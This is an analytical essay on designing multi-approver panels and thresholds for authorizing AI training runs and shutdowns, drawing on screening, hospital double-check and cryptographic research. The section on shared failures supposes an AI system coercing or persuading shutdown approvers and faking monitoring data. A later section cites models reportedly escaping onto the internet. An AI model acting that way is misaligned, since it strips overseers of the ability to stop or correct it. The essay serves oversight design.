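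Approvers' signatures on a test request are valid, so the examiner must ensure that no machine acts on them. The cluster could also require a final signature from the developer, which the examiner never supplies. The same precaution, with a different final signature, would allow realistic shutdown drills that can show which approvers fail to respond to a clear emergency.

### Too few training runs

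Airports and hospitals can test their staff often because they handle thousands of cases. A panel for the largest training runs might see ten real requests a year. If examiners added ten fake ones each year, half of the requests would be tests, and each approver would still need three years to complete 30 of them. By then the panel's members and the technology might have changed.

The real requests add little information. If 5% of them are bad, the panel will see a bad one every two years on average, and nobody may ever find out that it was bad, because a reckless run may happen to cause no harm.

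Fake requests for very large runs are also hard to disguise, because an approver may know which companies have enough chips and what they are planning. Examiners could collect more data by testing approvers on smaller parts of their job, such as finding the error in one safety evaluation. But an approver who is good at finding errors may still make poor decisions about whole training runs.

### Planted threats in airport screening

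Many airports use threat image projection, which inserts X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into images of passengers' bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many airports require screeners who find too few of these planted items to retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Screeners at the European airport in the study found 88% of the planted items.

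That rate is useful only if planted threats look like real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 of the airport's test images, with at least 12 ratings per image. After correcting for the extra missed images in their sample, they found that 34% contained a visible artifact or an unrealistic scene. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object. In others, a gun lay on top of a small purse, an unrealistic place to hide it. These problems affected 65% of images of loose items in a tray, but only 8% of images of bags.

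The raters knew that every image was a test, so 34% isn't the proportion that screeners would recognize at work. But recognizing some test images could still inflate the 88% rate. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners in undercover tests in the United States. The gap shows how much a detection rate can depend on the way examiners test, but it doesn't measure the effect of realism, because the two figures come from different countries and kinds of test.

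Recognizable tests are a bigger problem on an approval panel than elsewhere, because the person being tested may be dishonest. A bribed approver who can spot the fake requests could refuse all of them and approve anything else. Examiners would do better to alter real requests than to invent new ones, and to ask former approvers whether they can tell the altered requests from real ones.

### Missing what rarely appears

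People are also more likely to miss bad cases when those cases are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this with an artificial baggage-screening task in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that their miss rate increased fourfold when they reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%.

The effect can be larger for individual kinds of threat. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched luggage for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

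*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why this happens. When targets were rare, people could still distinguish them from harmless items about as well, but they required more evidence before reporting one. This shift was larger in experiments where people were told after every case whether they had been right. When almost every case is harmless, that feedback mostly confirms that nothing was wrong. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average shift may be overestimated.

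Seeded cases can counteract the low-prevalence effect by making bad cases more common. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Mixing 50 extra displays that always contained a T with 250 ordinary ones improved detection in the ordinary ones without increasing false alarms. The students got feedback only on the extra displays. In a later experiment with 32 students and two possible targets, seeded displays raised the detection rate from 68.0% to 75.6%.

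The benefit didn't extend to targets that the researchers never seeded. In one experiment, Becker and colleagues asked 160 students to look for both T and O. When every seeded display contained the same letter, the students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in another experiment suggested that seeding drew participants' attention towards shapes resembling the common target. A panel whose test requests always contain a falsified biology score might get no better at noticing undeclared chips.

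Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce missed targets, including having two people search together. The only one that helped was giving searchers bursts of frequent targets with feedback, but this also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan.

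All of these experiments involve looking at pictures, usually for seconds. Approvers may spend weeks on a safety report and can ask the developer questions, so the exact rates don't apply to them. But an approver who has seen 40 sound requests in a row also has reason to expect the next one to be sound.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

If the panel has no known answers, it can still compare the approvers with one another. Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) introduced a method for doctors who assess the same patients. Applied to approvers, it works like this:

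1. Guess the right answer to each past request, for example by taking the majority verdict.
2. Treat those guesses as correct and estimate how often each approver errs on sound and on bad requests.
3. Use the error rates to calculate how likely each request is to be bad, giving more weight to reliable approvers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

A simple case shows why this is possible at all. Suppose three approvers make independent errors and are equally likely to err on sound and bad requests. Let pᵢ be the probability that approver i is right, and let Aᵢⱼ be the proportion of requests on which approvers i and j agree. Then:

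2Aᵢⱼ − 1 = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1)

If approvers 1 and 2 agree on 82% of requests, and each agrees with approver 3 on 58%, the three equations give an accuracy of 90% for approvers 1 and 2 and 60% for approver 3. Accuracies of 10%, 10% and 40% would produce the same agreement rates, so choosing between the two solutions requires assuming that most approvers are usually right.

Collusion can make dishonest approvers look more accurate than an honest one. Suppose approver 3 is honest and right 90% of the time, while approvers 1 and 2 always cast the same vote and are right only 60% of the time. Approvers 1 and 2 agree with each other on every request and with approver 3 on 58% of them. The same equations then give approvers 1 and 2 an estimated accuracy of 100% and approver 3 an estimated accuracy of 58%. If a falsified safety report deceives all three, they agree completely, and each gets an estimated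 accuracy of 100%.

Investigators could look for suspiciously high agreement between approvers. Two approvers who each make independent errors 10% of the time should disagree on 18% of requests, so they would almost never agree on 100 requests in a row by chance. Over only ten requests, though, they have a 14% chance of agreeing on all of them. Honest approvers may also agree more often because most requests are easy, or because both rely on the same report.

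### Rewarding sincere verdicts

Peer prediction pays people according to how well their reports predict what others report. This gives approvers a reason to report sincerely even if nobody ever learns the right answer. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser described the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005).

Suppose 20% of requests are bad and every approver judges correctly 90% of the time. If approver 3 thinks a request is bad, there is a 65% chance that a randomly chosen colleague will call it bad too. If approver 3 thinks it is sound, the chance is only 12%. The payment system therefore treats a report of "bad" as a forecast of 65% and a report of "sound" as a forecast of 12%. It then pays:

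1 − (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the colleague says "bad" and 0 otherwise. If the colleague is sincere, an approver who thinks the request is bad can expect 0.77 for saying "bad" and 0.49 for saying "sound".

If all the approvers agree to say "sound" every time, each earns about 0.99, while sincere reporting earns 0.86 on average. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) addresses this by subtracting the agreement that approvers show on unrelated requests, so always saying "sound" earns nothing. But conspirators could still agree to base their votes on an irrelevant feature that varies, such as whether the order's digest is an even number.

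Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) proposes asking people both for their own answer and for a prediction of how everyone will answer. The method rewards accurate predictions and answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Someone who sees a flaw in a request will usually expect others to see it too, while those who miss it will underestimate how many people refuse.

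An answer's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric mean of its predicted shares. If all five approvers predict that 20% will refuse and 40% do, the two who refuse each score ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.69, and the three who approve each score ln(0.6/0.8) = −0.29.

Conspirators can manipulate the predictions. Suppose three of them approve a bad request but predict that only 10% of the panel will approve, while two honest approvers refuse and predict 40%. The geometric mean of the predictions for approval is about 17%, well below the actual 60%, so approval scores 1.24 and refusal scores −0.65. The conspirators lose points for their inaccurate predictions, but they still score higher overall than the honest approvers if the answer and prediction scores count equally. Prelec's guarantee also depends on having many respondents, though in 2012 Witkowski and Parkes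 published a version for groups as small as three.

Both kinds of payment fail when honest approvers share the same bad information. If the developer has deceived the whole panel, approvers get paid for sincere but wrong reports. The payments would also have to compete with a bribe, which might be worth millions.

### Second checks in hospitals

These methods work best when approvers judge separately, and hospitals provide evidence on how often people do. Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) reviewed 13 studies of the practice and rated three as good quality. One of the three found significantly fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and one measured only whether nurses followed the policy.

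Double-checking may fail to reduce errors because the second check is rarely independent. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The hospital required double-checking for 3,563 of those doses. One nurse shared information that could influence the other in 92.5% of these checks, and the two nurses checked independently in only 1.0%. Required double-checking was not significantly associated with fewer errors.

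Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it. This could mean that voluntary checks are more careful, or that the nurses who chose to do them were more careful in general.

Experiments give stronger evidence because researchers can plant errors and randomly assign the type of check. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026) tested 82 nurses in 41 two-hour simulations, with 640 opportunities to detect an error. Nurses detected 66.3% of errors when one person checked and 77.7% when two checked independently.

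If two equally good nurses made completely independent errors, they should have detected about 89%, since both would miss only 0.337² = 11%. Some of the shortfall is unsurprising because some errors are hard for everyone to find. But the researchers also found social loafing, which means making less effort because somebody else shares the task:

| Nurses' clinical experience | One check | Two independent checks |
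|---|---|---|
| Under five years | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% |

The less experienced nurses' detection rate was 26% higher when they checked alone than when they went first in a pair. This difference wasn't statistically significant, so it doesn't show that a second check harmed their performance.

Whether a second check catches an error also depends on the kind of error. Douglass, Elder, Watson and colleagues (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, tested emergency and critical-care nurses with a simulated patient. According to ECRI's *Independent Double Checks*, a second check raised detection of a wrong vial from 54% to 100%, but detection of a wrong dose only from 9% to 33%. Comparing a label is easier than recalculating a dose from the patient's weight. Approvers of training runs will likewise find some errors easily, such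 as a wrong cluster name, but an inadequate safety test could get past the whole panel.

Specific instructions can help checkers catch errors. ECRI, a patient-safety organization, also cites an experiment in which a second nurse used a checklist to look for wrong-patient errors. The detection rate was 15% with an ordinary checklist and 80% with one that told the nurse to verify the patient's identifiers. An approval form could ask approvers to calculate the number of operations themselves instead of ticking a box to confirm the developer's figure.

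### Committing to a verdict before seeing the others

Hashing can help to keep the approvers' judgements separate. Each approver commits to a verdict before seeing anybody else's:

1. Approver i reviews the evidence alone, then writes a verdict and reasons.
2. The approver's software picks a random salt and computes cᵢ = H(order, i, verdict, reasons, salt).
3. The approver signs cᵢ and publishes it before a deadline.
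4. After the deadline, all the approvers reveal their verdicts, reasons and salts, and anyone can recompute the digests.
5. The approvers discuss the request and then sign either the order or a refusal.

Nobody can copy a colleague's verdict from its digest or change their own verdict after seeing the others. As in the digest list for shares, the salt prevents anyone from guessing the verdict behind a digest, and the approver's number prevents anyone from passing off a colleague's digest as their own.

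The record preserves the approvers' first opinions. If approver 3 wrote "refuse, because weekly tests are too infrequent" and signed the order an hour later, investigators can ask what changed. The approver may have been persuaded during the discussion, or bribed. The record also prevents an approver who raised no concerns from producing a backdated warning after an accident.

Investigators can also check approvers' written reasons. A bribed approver has to explain why a reckless run is acceptable, and the explanation may contradict the evidence or closely resemble a colleague's. Written reasons are weaker evidence than they once were, because an AI model can write a plausible and distinctive justification in seconds.

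If the panel doesn't use verifiable secret sharing for the verdicts, an approver who dislikes the early results could refuse to reveal their own. The panel can then record the refusal as a failure to vote.

Even with commitments, conspirators can agree on a verdict before step 1, and one false safety report can mislead everyone. A briber can also use the published digest to confirm an approver's verdict, just as they can confirm a share, but can't be sure what the approver will sign in step 5.

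For some important decisions, Schrock recommends instead that each approver see the previous approvers' decisions before signing. This is partly a defense against an attacker who shows different people different descriptions of the same order. But it also encourages approvers to follow their colleagues, as the hospital nurses may have done. Committing first and comparing afterwards protects against both problems, because approvers decide before seeing their colleagues' decisions and can still discover in step 5 that they received different descriptions.

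### Review times and refusal rates

A signing system can record when each approver received a request, first opened it and approved it. Someone who approves a 400-page safety report four minutes after opening it would have had to read 100 pages a minute to finish it. Schrock suggests that whoever relies on the approvals could set a minimum review time and give less weight to faster approvals.

A short time between opening a report and signing it is stronger evidence of a careless review than a long time is of a careful one, because an approver can leave the report open unread before signing. A fast approval can also be innocent if, for example, the approver read a printed copy the day before. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* makes a similar point about hospital records, which may show that two nurses completed a check without showing that it was independent or attentive.

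The records usually come from whoever operates the approval system. A dishonest operator could make a five-minute review look like a five-day one, or make an honest approver look careless. Schrock recommends treating unsigned records with suspicion and suggests that the operator sign them. A signature makes later changes detectable, but the operator could still sign false times. If approvers' own devices also recorded the times, investigators could compare the two sets of records.

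Schrock also suggests monitoring how often approvers refuse. Someone who never refuses may not be reading the requests, but it would take many decisions to tell. If an honest approver has an independent 20% chance of refusing each request, they still have an 11% chance of approving ten in a row. Schrock's advice to reserve panels for rare, serious decisions should reduce approvers' fatigue, but it also leaves less data for identifying careless ones.

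### Raising a silent alarm

An approver under threat may want someone to notice. In the earlier emergency-salt example, approver 3 had two salts for the same share, one of which would alert the combiner. *Panic Passwords*, by Clark and Hengartner, analyzes the equivalent arrangement for passwords and shows two ways to defeat it, both of which assume that the person making the threat knows how the system works.

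In the first, the coercer makes the victim log in twice with different passwords, one of which must be the ordinary one. This sets off the alarm, so it suits a coercer who needs only one genuine result, but not a burglar who needs to avoid the police. A coercer who wanted to start a training run might accept an alarm if the run could finish, or if thieves could copy the model, before anyone responded.

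Clark and Hengartner's remedy is to lock the account whenever someone uses two different passwords within a set period. The lock must work the same way whichever password came first, or it would reveal which one was genuine.

In the second attack, the coercer makes the victim write down both passwords and picks one at random, which avoids the alarm half the time. With nine panic passwords, that chance would fall to one in ten, but a persistent coercer, such as an employer or a government, could still work through a short list. Clark and Hengartner therefore want a practically unlimited supply of panic passwords that follow a simple rule, along with many invalid passwords so that a typing mistake doesn't raise the alarm. For example, any five dictionary words other than the real five could raise it, while a misspelled word would be rejected.

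A public share check makes it much harder for a coerced approver to raise an alarm by sending a false share, because the coercer can test the share against the digest list or Feldman's commitments. An emergency salt passes the check only because the dealer published its digest in advance, and the dealer can publish only a finite number of digests.

The alarm therefore has to be in something the coercer can't check. *Funkspiel Schemes* (Håstad, Jonsson et al., 2013) describes a way to do this when an attacker breaks into a device such as a smartcard. "Funkspiel" is German for "radio game", the wartime practice of capturing enemy radio operators and using their transmitters to send false messages.

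An approver's signing device could use their simplest scheme as follows:

1. The device and an alarm center start with the same secret number.
2. For each approval, the device uses a one-way function to derive two numbers from its current secret: a temporary key and the next secret. It then erases the current secret.
3. The device signs the order as usual and attaches a short code, computed from the order and the temporary key.
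4. The alarm center, which can derive the same sequence of keys, checks the code.
5. If the device detects a break-in, it replaces its secret with a random number. The signatures remain valid, but the codes no longer match.

An attacker who opens the device finds a random-looking number either way. Because the function is one-way, the attacker can't work backwards to the earlier secrets and test them against old codes. A ten-bit code is enough for more than 99% reliability, since a wrong code would match by chance about once in 1,024 times.

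Replacing the signing key itself wouldn't work because, as Håstad and colleagues point out, an attacker with earlier signatures from the card would notice the change. A panel's public keys are available to everyone, so a coercer could notice even sooner. The code avoids this problem because only the alarm center can check it. However, a coercer with an informant there could learn that the alarm had gone off.

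The scheme responds to physical tampering, but someone who threatens an approver may never tamper with the device. The panel could add a distress PIN that makes the device replace its secret. Håstad and colleagues warn that an attacker who has records of earlier sessions and can break into the device can tell a distress PIN from a normal one. The PIN would therefore work better against someone who only watches the approver sign.

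Someone also has to believe the alarm. In 1942, German agents captured Lauwers, an Allied radio operator in the Netherlands whose security check was to corrupt every sixteenth letter of a message. In two of the three messages the Germans already had, that letter was the "o" in "stop", so Lauwers told them the check was to misspell "stop", and they believed him. The messages he then sent under German control lacked the real check, but the Allies were used to poor telegraphy and assumed the omission was a mistake.

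The response must not reveal the alarm either. If the cluster refuses an order immediately, the coercer knows the approver raised the alarm. A fixed waiting period before every approved training run would give the alarm center time to act while everything appeared normal. A shutdown order can't wait. A coercer who wants to block one will also probably force the approver to stay silent, which leaves no message to carry the code. If the panel required a signed answer to every shutdown request, even a forced refusal could carry an alarm.

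## Choosing the threshold for starting and for stopping

Seeded cases and suspicious voting patterns may not expose a compromised approver until a reckless training run has finished or a shutdown has failed. Until then, the panel's main protection is the choice of k and n, which determines how many approvers an attacker has to control.

### Capture and blocking

Suppose c of the n approvers are compromised and work together. They can supply c valid approvals, so they can force an order through by themselves if c ≥ k. We call this capture.

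The c compromised approvers can also block an order by refusing or staying silent, which leaves n − c honest approvers. The order fails if n − c < k, so blocking requires c ≥ n − k + 1. Sending false shares doesn't lower this number if the combiner can identify and discard them.

Under a 3-of-5 rule, capture and blocking each take three approvers. Under 4-of-5, capture takes four and blocking takes two. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives the number of votes needed to block as n − k, which is one too few. If two approvers refuse under a 3-of-5 rule, the other three can still act.

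In a k-of-n panel, k compromised approvers can force an approval, and n − k + 1 can block one by refusing to sign. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so raising k on a panel of fixed size makes forcing an approval harder but blocking one easier. Only a larger panel can make both harder. To stop f compromised approvers from doing either, a panel needs at least 2f + 1 members, or five if f is 2.

A group of c compromised approvers, where c is less than k, can still get a bad request approved if k − c honest approvers mistakenly approve it too.

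### Five approvers with a 5% risk each

Suppose each of five approvers has a 5% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. The 5% is illustrative, because no such panel exists to measure. There are ten ways to choose three approvers out of five, so the chance that exactly three are compromised is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² = 0.113%. Adding the chances for four and five gives a 0.116% chance that at least three are compromised.

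| Rule | Chance of enough compromised approvers for capture | Chance of enough compromised approvers for blocking |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2-of-5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

A single official with the same 5% risk, such as the Secretary in the AI Kill Switch Act, would have a 5% chance of being able to do either, about 43 times the chance for the 3-of-5 panel. These figures somewhat overstate the danger, because three approvers bribed by three different companies may not want the same thing.

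Moving from 3-of-5 to 4-of-5 lowers the chance of capture by 0.113 percentage points and raises the chance of blocking by 2.14 points, 19 times as much. If attackers are equally likely to attempt either, the stricter rule is worthwhile only if a wrongful approval would do more than 19 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a legitimate request. The ratio is 6,859 for the step from 4-of-5 to 5-of-5, so proposals to give every party a veto over training runs have a much harder condition to meet.

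A 4-of-7 panel would reduce both chances to about 0.02% if the two extra approvers were as trustworthy and independent as the first five.

Honest mistakes are more dangerous than capture in this example. Suppose an honest approver misses a bad request 10% of the time. If two members of a 3-of-5 panel are compromised, the request passes if any of the other three misses it, which has a 1 − 0.9³ = 27% chance of happening. Allowing for every possible number of compromised approvers, a bad request has about a 2.4% chance of getting three approvals, roughly 21 times the chance from capture alone. A 4-of-5 rule would cut the 2.4% to 0.2%.

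### When several approvers fail together

All of these numbers depend on the approvers being independent, which is hard to achieve. An employer can threaten to fire every approver on its payroll. A government can pass a law compelling its citizens to sign. A supplier can ship the same flawed signing device to the whole panel, and one false briefing can deceive everyone who reads it. The three Bybit signers had separate keys, but attackers deceived all of them by altering one website.

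Suppose all five approvers use devices from one supplier, and there is a 1% chance that attackers have tampered with all of them. Suppose also that, if the devices are sound, each approver has a 4.04% chance of being compromised in some other way. Each approver's total risk is still 5%:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0404 = 0.05

The chance of capture is very different, though:

| Rule | Capture, independent approvers | Capture, shared device supplier |
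|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 1.06% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 1.00% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 1.00% |

Raising the threshold from three to five now adds almost no protection, because an attacker who controls the devices can produce all five signatures. Vetting the approvers one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem, since nobody's individual risk has changed. Buying some of the devices from a second supplier would protect this panel more than a higher threshold would.

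Aarne and Petrie suggest a way to protect AI chips from a dishonest supplier, and it could also work for signing devices. Two rival blocs would each build a security processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if the two processors' outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor would not be enough to forge an output. But this is a 2-of-2 rule inside the device, so either bloc could make the device lock by building a processor that gives wrong answers.

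Employers and governments are easier to deal with, because the panel can limit how many seats each one has. An organization should have no more than k − 1 seats, so that it can't approve a decision by itself, and no more than n − k, so that it can't block one. That allows two seats under 3-of-5 but only one under 4-of-5. Aarne and Petrie expect that states would have an incentive to make their representatives vote as a bloc, so a country's representatives shouldn't be treated as independent just because they hold separate seats.

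During a shutdown, the AI system itself may be the common cause. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, list four reasons why nobody might stop a dangerous system before the authorities had to consider cutting its electricity:

- The developer is unwilling to act.
- The developer is unable to act.
- The system has turned the company's own credentials and monitoring against it.
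- Nobody can agree quickly enough that the system is out of control.

A capable system could cause all four by persuading or coercing the people who would give the order, or by faking monitoring data so that nobody sees a reason to give it. Multiplying four small probabilities would then badly underestimate the chance that they all happen together. A shutdown panel therefore needs some evidence that the system can't alter, such as power readings from the utility company.

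### Different thresholds for starting and stopping

If a panel wrongly blocks a training run, the developer loses time and money but can apply again, whereas wrongly approving one may produce a dangerous model that thieves can copy before anyone notices. A high threshold therefore suits decisions to start a run, and 4-of-5 is reasonable for a panel of independent institutions that can take weeks to decide.

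A blocked shutdown order leaves a dangerous system running, perhaps while it does more damage every hour. An unnecessary shutdown interrupts a service that people may depend on. If the blocked order is much worse, the threshold for shutdown should be low. Under 2-of-5, compromised approvers have a 0.003% chance of being able to block a shutdown and a 2.3% chance of being able to force an unnecessary one.

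Approvers are also harder to reach in an emergency. Suppose each honest approver has a 10% chance of being asleep, traveling or too unsure to act in time. If we also count the 5% risk of compromise, a panel that kept its 4-of-5 training-run threshold for shutdowns would fail to carry out a necessary shutdown about 16% of the time. The failure rate would be 2.4% under 3-of-5 and 0.2% under 2-of-5.

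A panel that records signed refusals can also set a threshold for them. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026), a design for authorizing actions by AI systems, sets one threshold for approvals and another for rejections. An action goes ahead only if it has enough approvals, too few rejections and no veto. If the votes neither approve nor reject the action, it goes to further review.

A panel of five approvers could require three approvals to start a training run and let two rejections stop it. Three honest approvers could then approve a run while the other two were ill. But three bribed approvers could not overrule two honest ones who both rejected the request. They would have to prevent one of the two from voting, for instance by keeping that person offline. However, two compromised approvers could block any run.

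### When a license has to be renewed

Embedded off-switches and expiring licenses require approval to keep a system running, rather than to stop it. If the system needs k of n approvals to continue, n − k + 1 refusals will stop it. A single 4-of-5 rule for starting and renewing a training run therefore requires four approvers to start it but lets any two stop it by not signing.

Under 1-of-5 renewal, by contrast, all five have to refuse in order to stop the system. Aarne and Petrie suggest a similar arrangement, in which a license from any one of several major states would be enough. This would prevent a group of rivals from disabling a country's chips. But one compromised government could keep a dangerous system running, which is also the weakness of the any-one-signature licenses that Petrie and colleagues describe.

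Since silence counts as refusal, absences and network failures can also stop a system. Suppose licenses last a week and each approver has an independent 1% chance of failing to respond in any given week. The chance of at least one accidental stoppage in a year is:

| Renewal rule | Refusals or absences that stop the system | Chance of an accidental stoppage in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 0.05% |
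| 4-of-5 | 2 | 5% |
| 5-of-5 | 1 | 93% |

Longer licenses, such as the multi-day ones Petrie suggests, reduce this risk but delay a deliberate stop. In an interview for Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI proposes a signal that must arrive every minute. A panel can't vote every minute, so a computer would have to send the signal on its behalf, and anyone who took over that computer could keep the system running after the panel had voted to stop it.

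In Aarne and Petrie's design, chips enforce rules that expire after a fixed time, such as three months. All the approvers, probably major states or groups of states, must sign any new rules, but a majority can extend the existing ones. Without the majority option, a state that had secretly freed its own chips from the rules could disable everyone else's by refusing to sign an extension.

With only three approvers, the majority rule also lets any two demand concessions from the third by threatening not to extend the rules. Letting a single approver extend the rules would prevent this, but a state could then publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centers.

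When every approver must sign, the most cautious one can block a license to run a system, but the one most willing to take risks can also block a new safety rule.

### The IACR's lost key

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) lost the result of its election because its decryption threshold was too high. The association used Helios, an electronic voting system that keeps votes encrypted until the trustees decrypt the result together. According to the IACR (2025), the three members of the election committee each held part of the key, and all three had to take part, which ensured that no two could collude to determine the outcome or read individual votes.

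One trustee then permanently lost a private key, which the association called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". The other two submitted their decryption shares, but nobody could obtain the result without the third. The association canceled the election and held another from November 21 to December 20, with the same voters and candidates. It also said it would adopt a 2-of-3 threshold and give trustees a written procedure.

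| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | 3-of-3 | 2-of-3 |
| Lost keys that prevent decryption | 1 | 2 |
| Trustees who could collude to read the votes | 3 | 2 |

heise online's *WTF* reported that collusion had seemed a much greater risk to the cryptographers than locking themselves out. The new rule gives up some protection against it. If each trustee had an independent 5% chance of losing a key, the change would reduce the chance of another failed election from 14% to 0.7%. If each also had a 5% chance of being willing to collude, it would raise the chance of enough colluders from 0.01% to 0.7%.

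Rerunning the election delayed the association by about a month. A similar loss could permanently disable AI chips with a public key built into their circuits. Petrie warns that this would happen if somebody destroyed every copy of the private key. If five governments split that key under a 5-of-5 rule and kept no backups, losing one share would have the same effect. Under a 3-of-5 rule, they could lose two shares and still use the key. Petrie also recommends using different keys for different batches of chips, so that losing or leaking one would affect only part of the supply.

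### How easy stopping should be

The main argument for making shutdown easy is that people can usually restart a system after a false alarm, but may be unable to undo the harm from a late shutdown. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, argues that a developer who notices a serious problem in another company's system could need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act.

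*AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a real incident in which OpenAI models that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face roamed the internet unchecked for four days. This is stronger evidence for better monitoring than for a lower threshold, because even a 1-of-5 rule won't stop an escaped system if nobody knows it has escaped.

Approvers may also hesitate to order a shutdown when they know one is needed. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that even where a kill switch is trivial to build, the incentives are against using it because a shutdown has competitive and operational costs. A panel whose members work for the developer would feel those costs most. With a low threshold, a few hesitant members can't prevent a shutdown.

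If one approver could stop a system, a rival company or hostile government might bribe that person to shut down one that hospitals or power companies relied on. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) note in *AI Kill Switches* that broader interventions can cause more collateral damage. Approvers could also order a shutdown by mistake. If each of five approvers had a 1% chance of raising a false alarm in any month, a 1-of-5 rule would have a 45% chance of causing at least one unnecessary shutdown in a year. Requiring two approvers to raise the same false alarm in the same month would reduce that to about 1%.

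Officials can misuse a shutdown power for political reasons without taking a bribe. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality at scale, so in practice the order shut the models down worldwide. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the United States has this power without any coherent legal framework for when to use it. Klaassen and Frazier make the same complaint about the proposed kill switches in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026). A panel would help only if its members didn't all answer to the same administration, because five officials whom one president can dismiss are closer to a single approver.

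A low threshold for stopping is less risky if the stop is narrow or short. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Salesforce's Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's whole account. A panel could let any one approver disconnect a single agent but require two to shut down a data center.

It could also make stopping easier than restarting. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require a country that discovers a training run above the permitted limits to halt it, and the run could resume only with approval from the treaty's technical body. The halt would need no vote, so compromised approvers would have nothing to block until someone asked to restart the run.

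For a system that is already in use, a panel could combine a short pause with 4-of-5 renewal:

1. Any one approver can pause the system for 24 hours by signing an order that gives a reason.
2. During the pause, all five approvers examine the evidence.
3. The system restarts only if four of them sign a new license, so it stays off if a second approver refuses.
4. Each approver can order only one pause every three months.

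One saboteur could pause the system for four days a year, and two working together could keep it off until somebody replaced them. To keep the system running after an honest approver paused it, an attacker would have to control or deceive the other four.

A saboteur could still choose the worst day, such as one when defenders needed the system to stop a cyberattack. Aarne and Petrie's baseline of uses that chips always allow would reduce the damage, since it could include running models that the authorities had already confirmed to be safe. They expect a full version to be very hard to build into early hardware.
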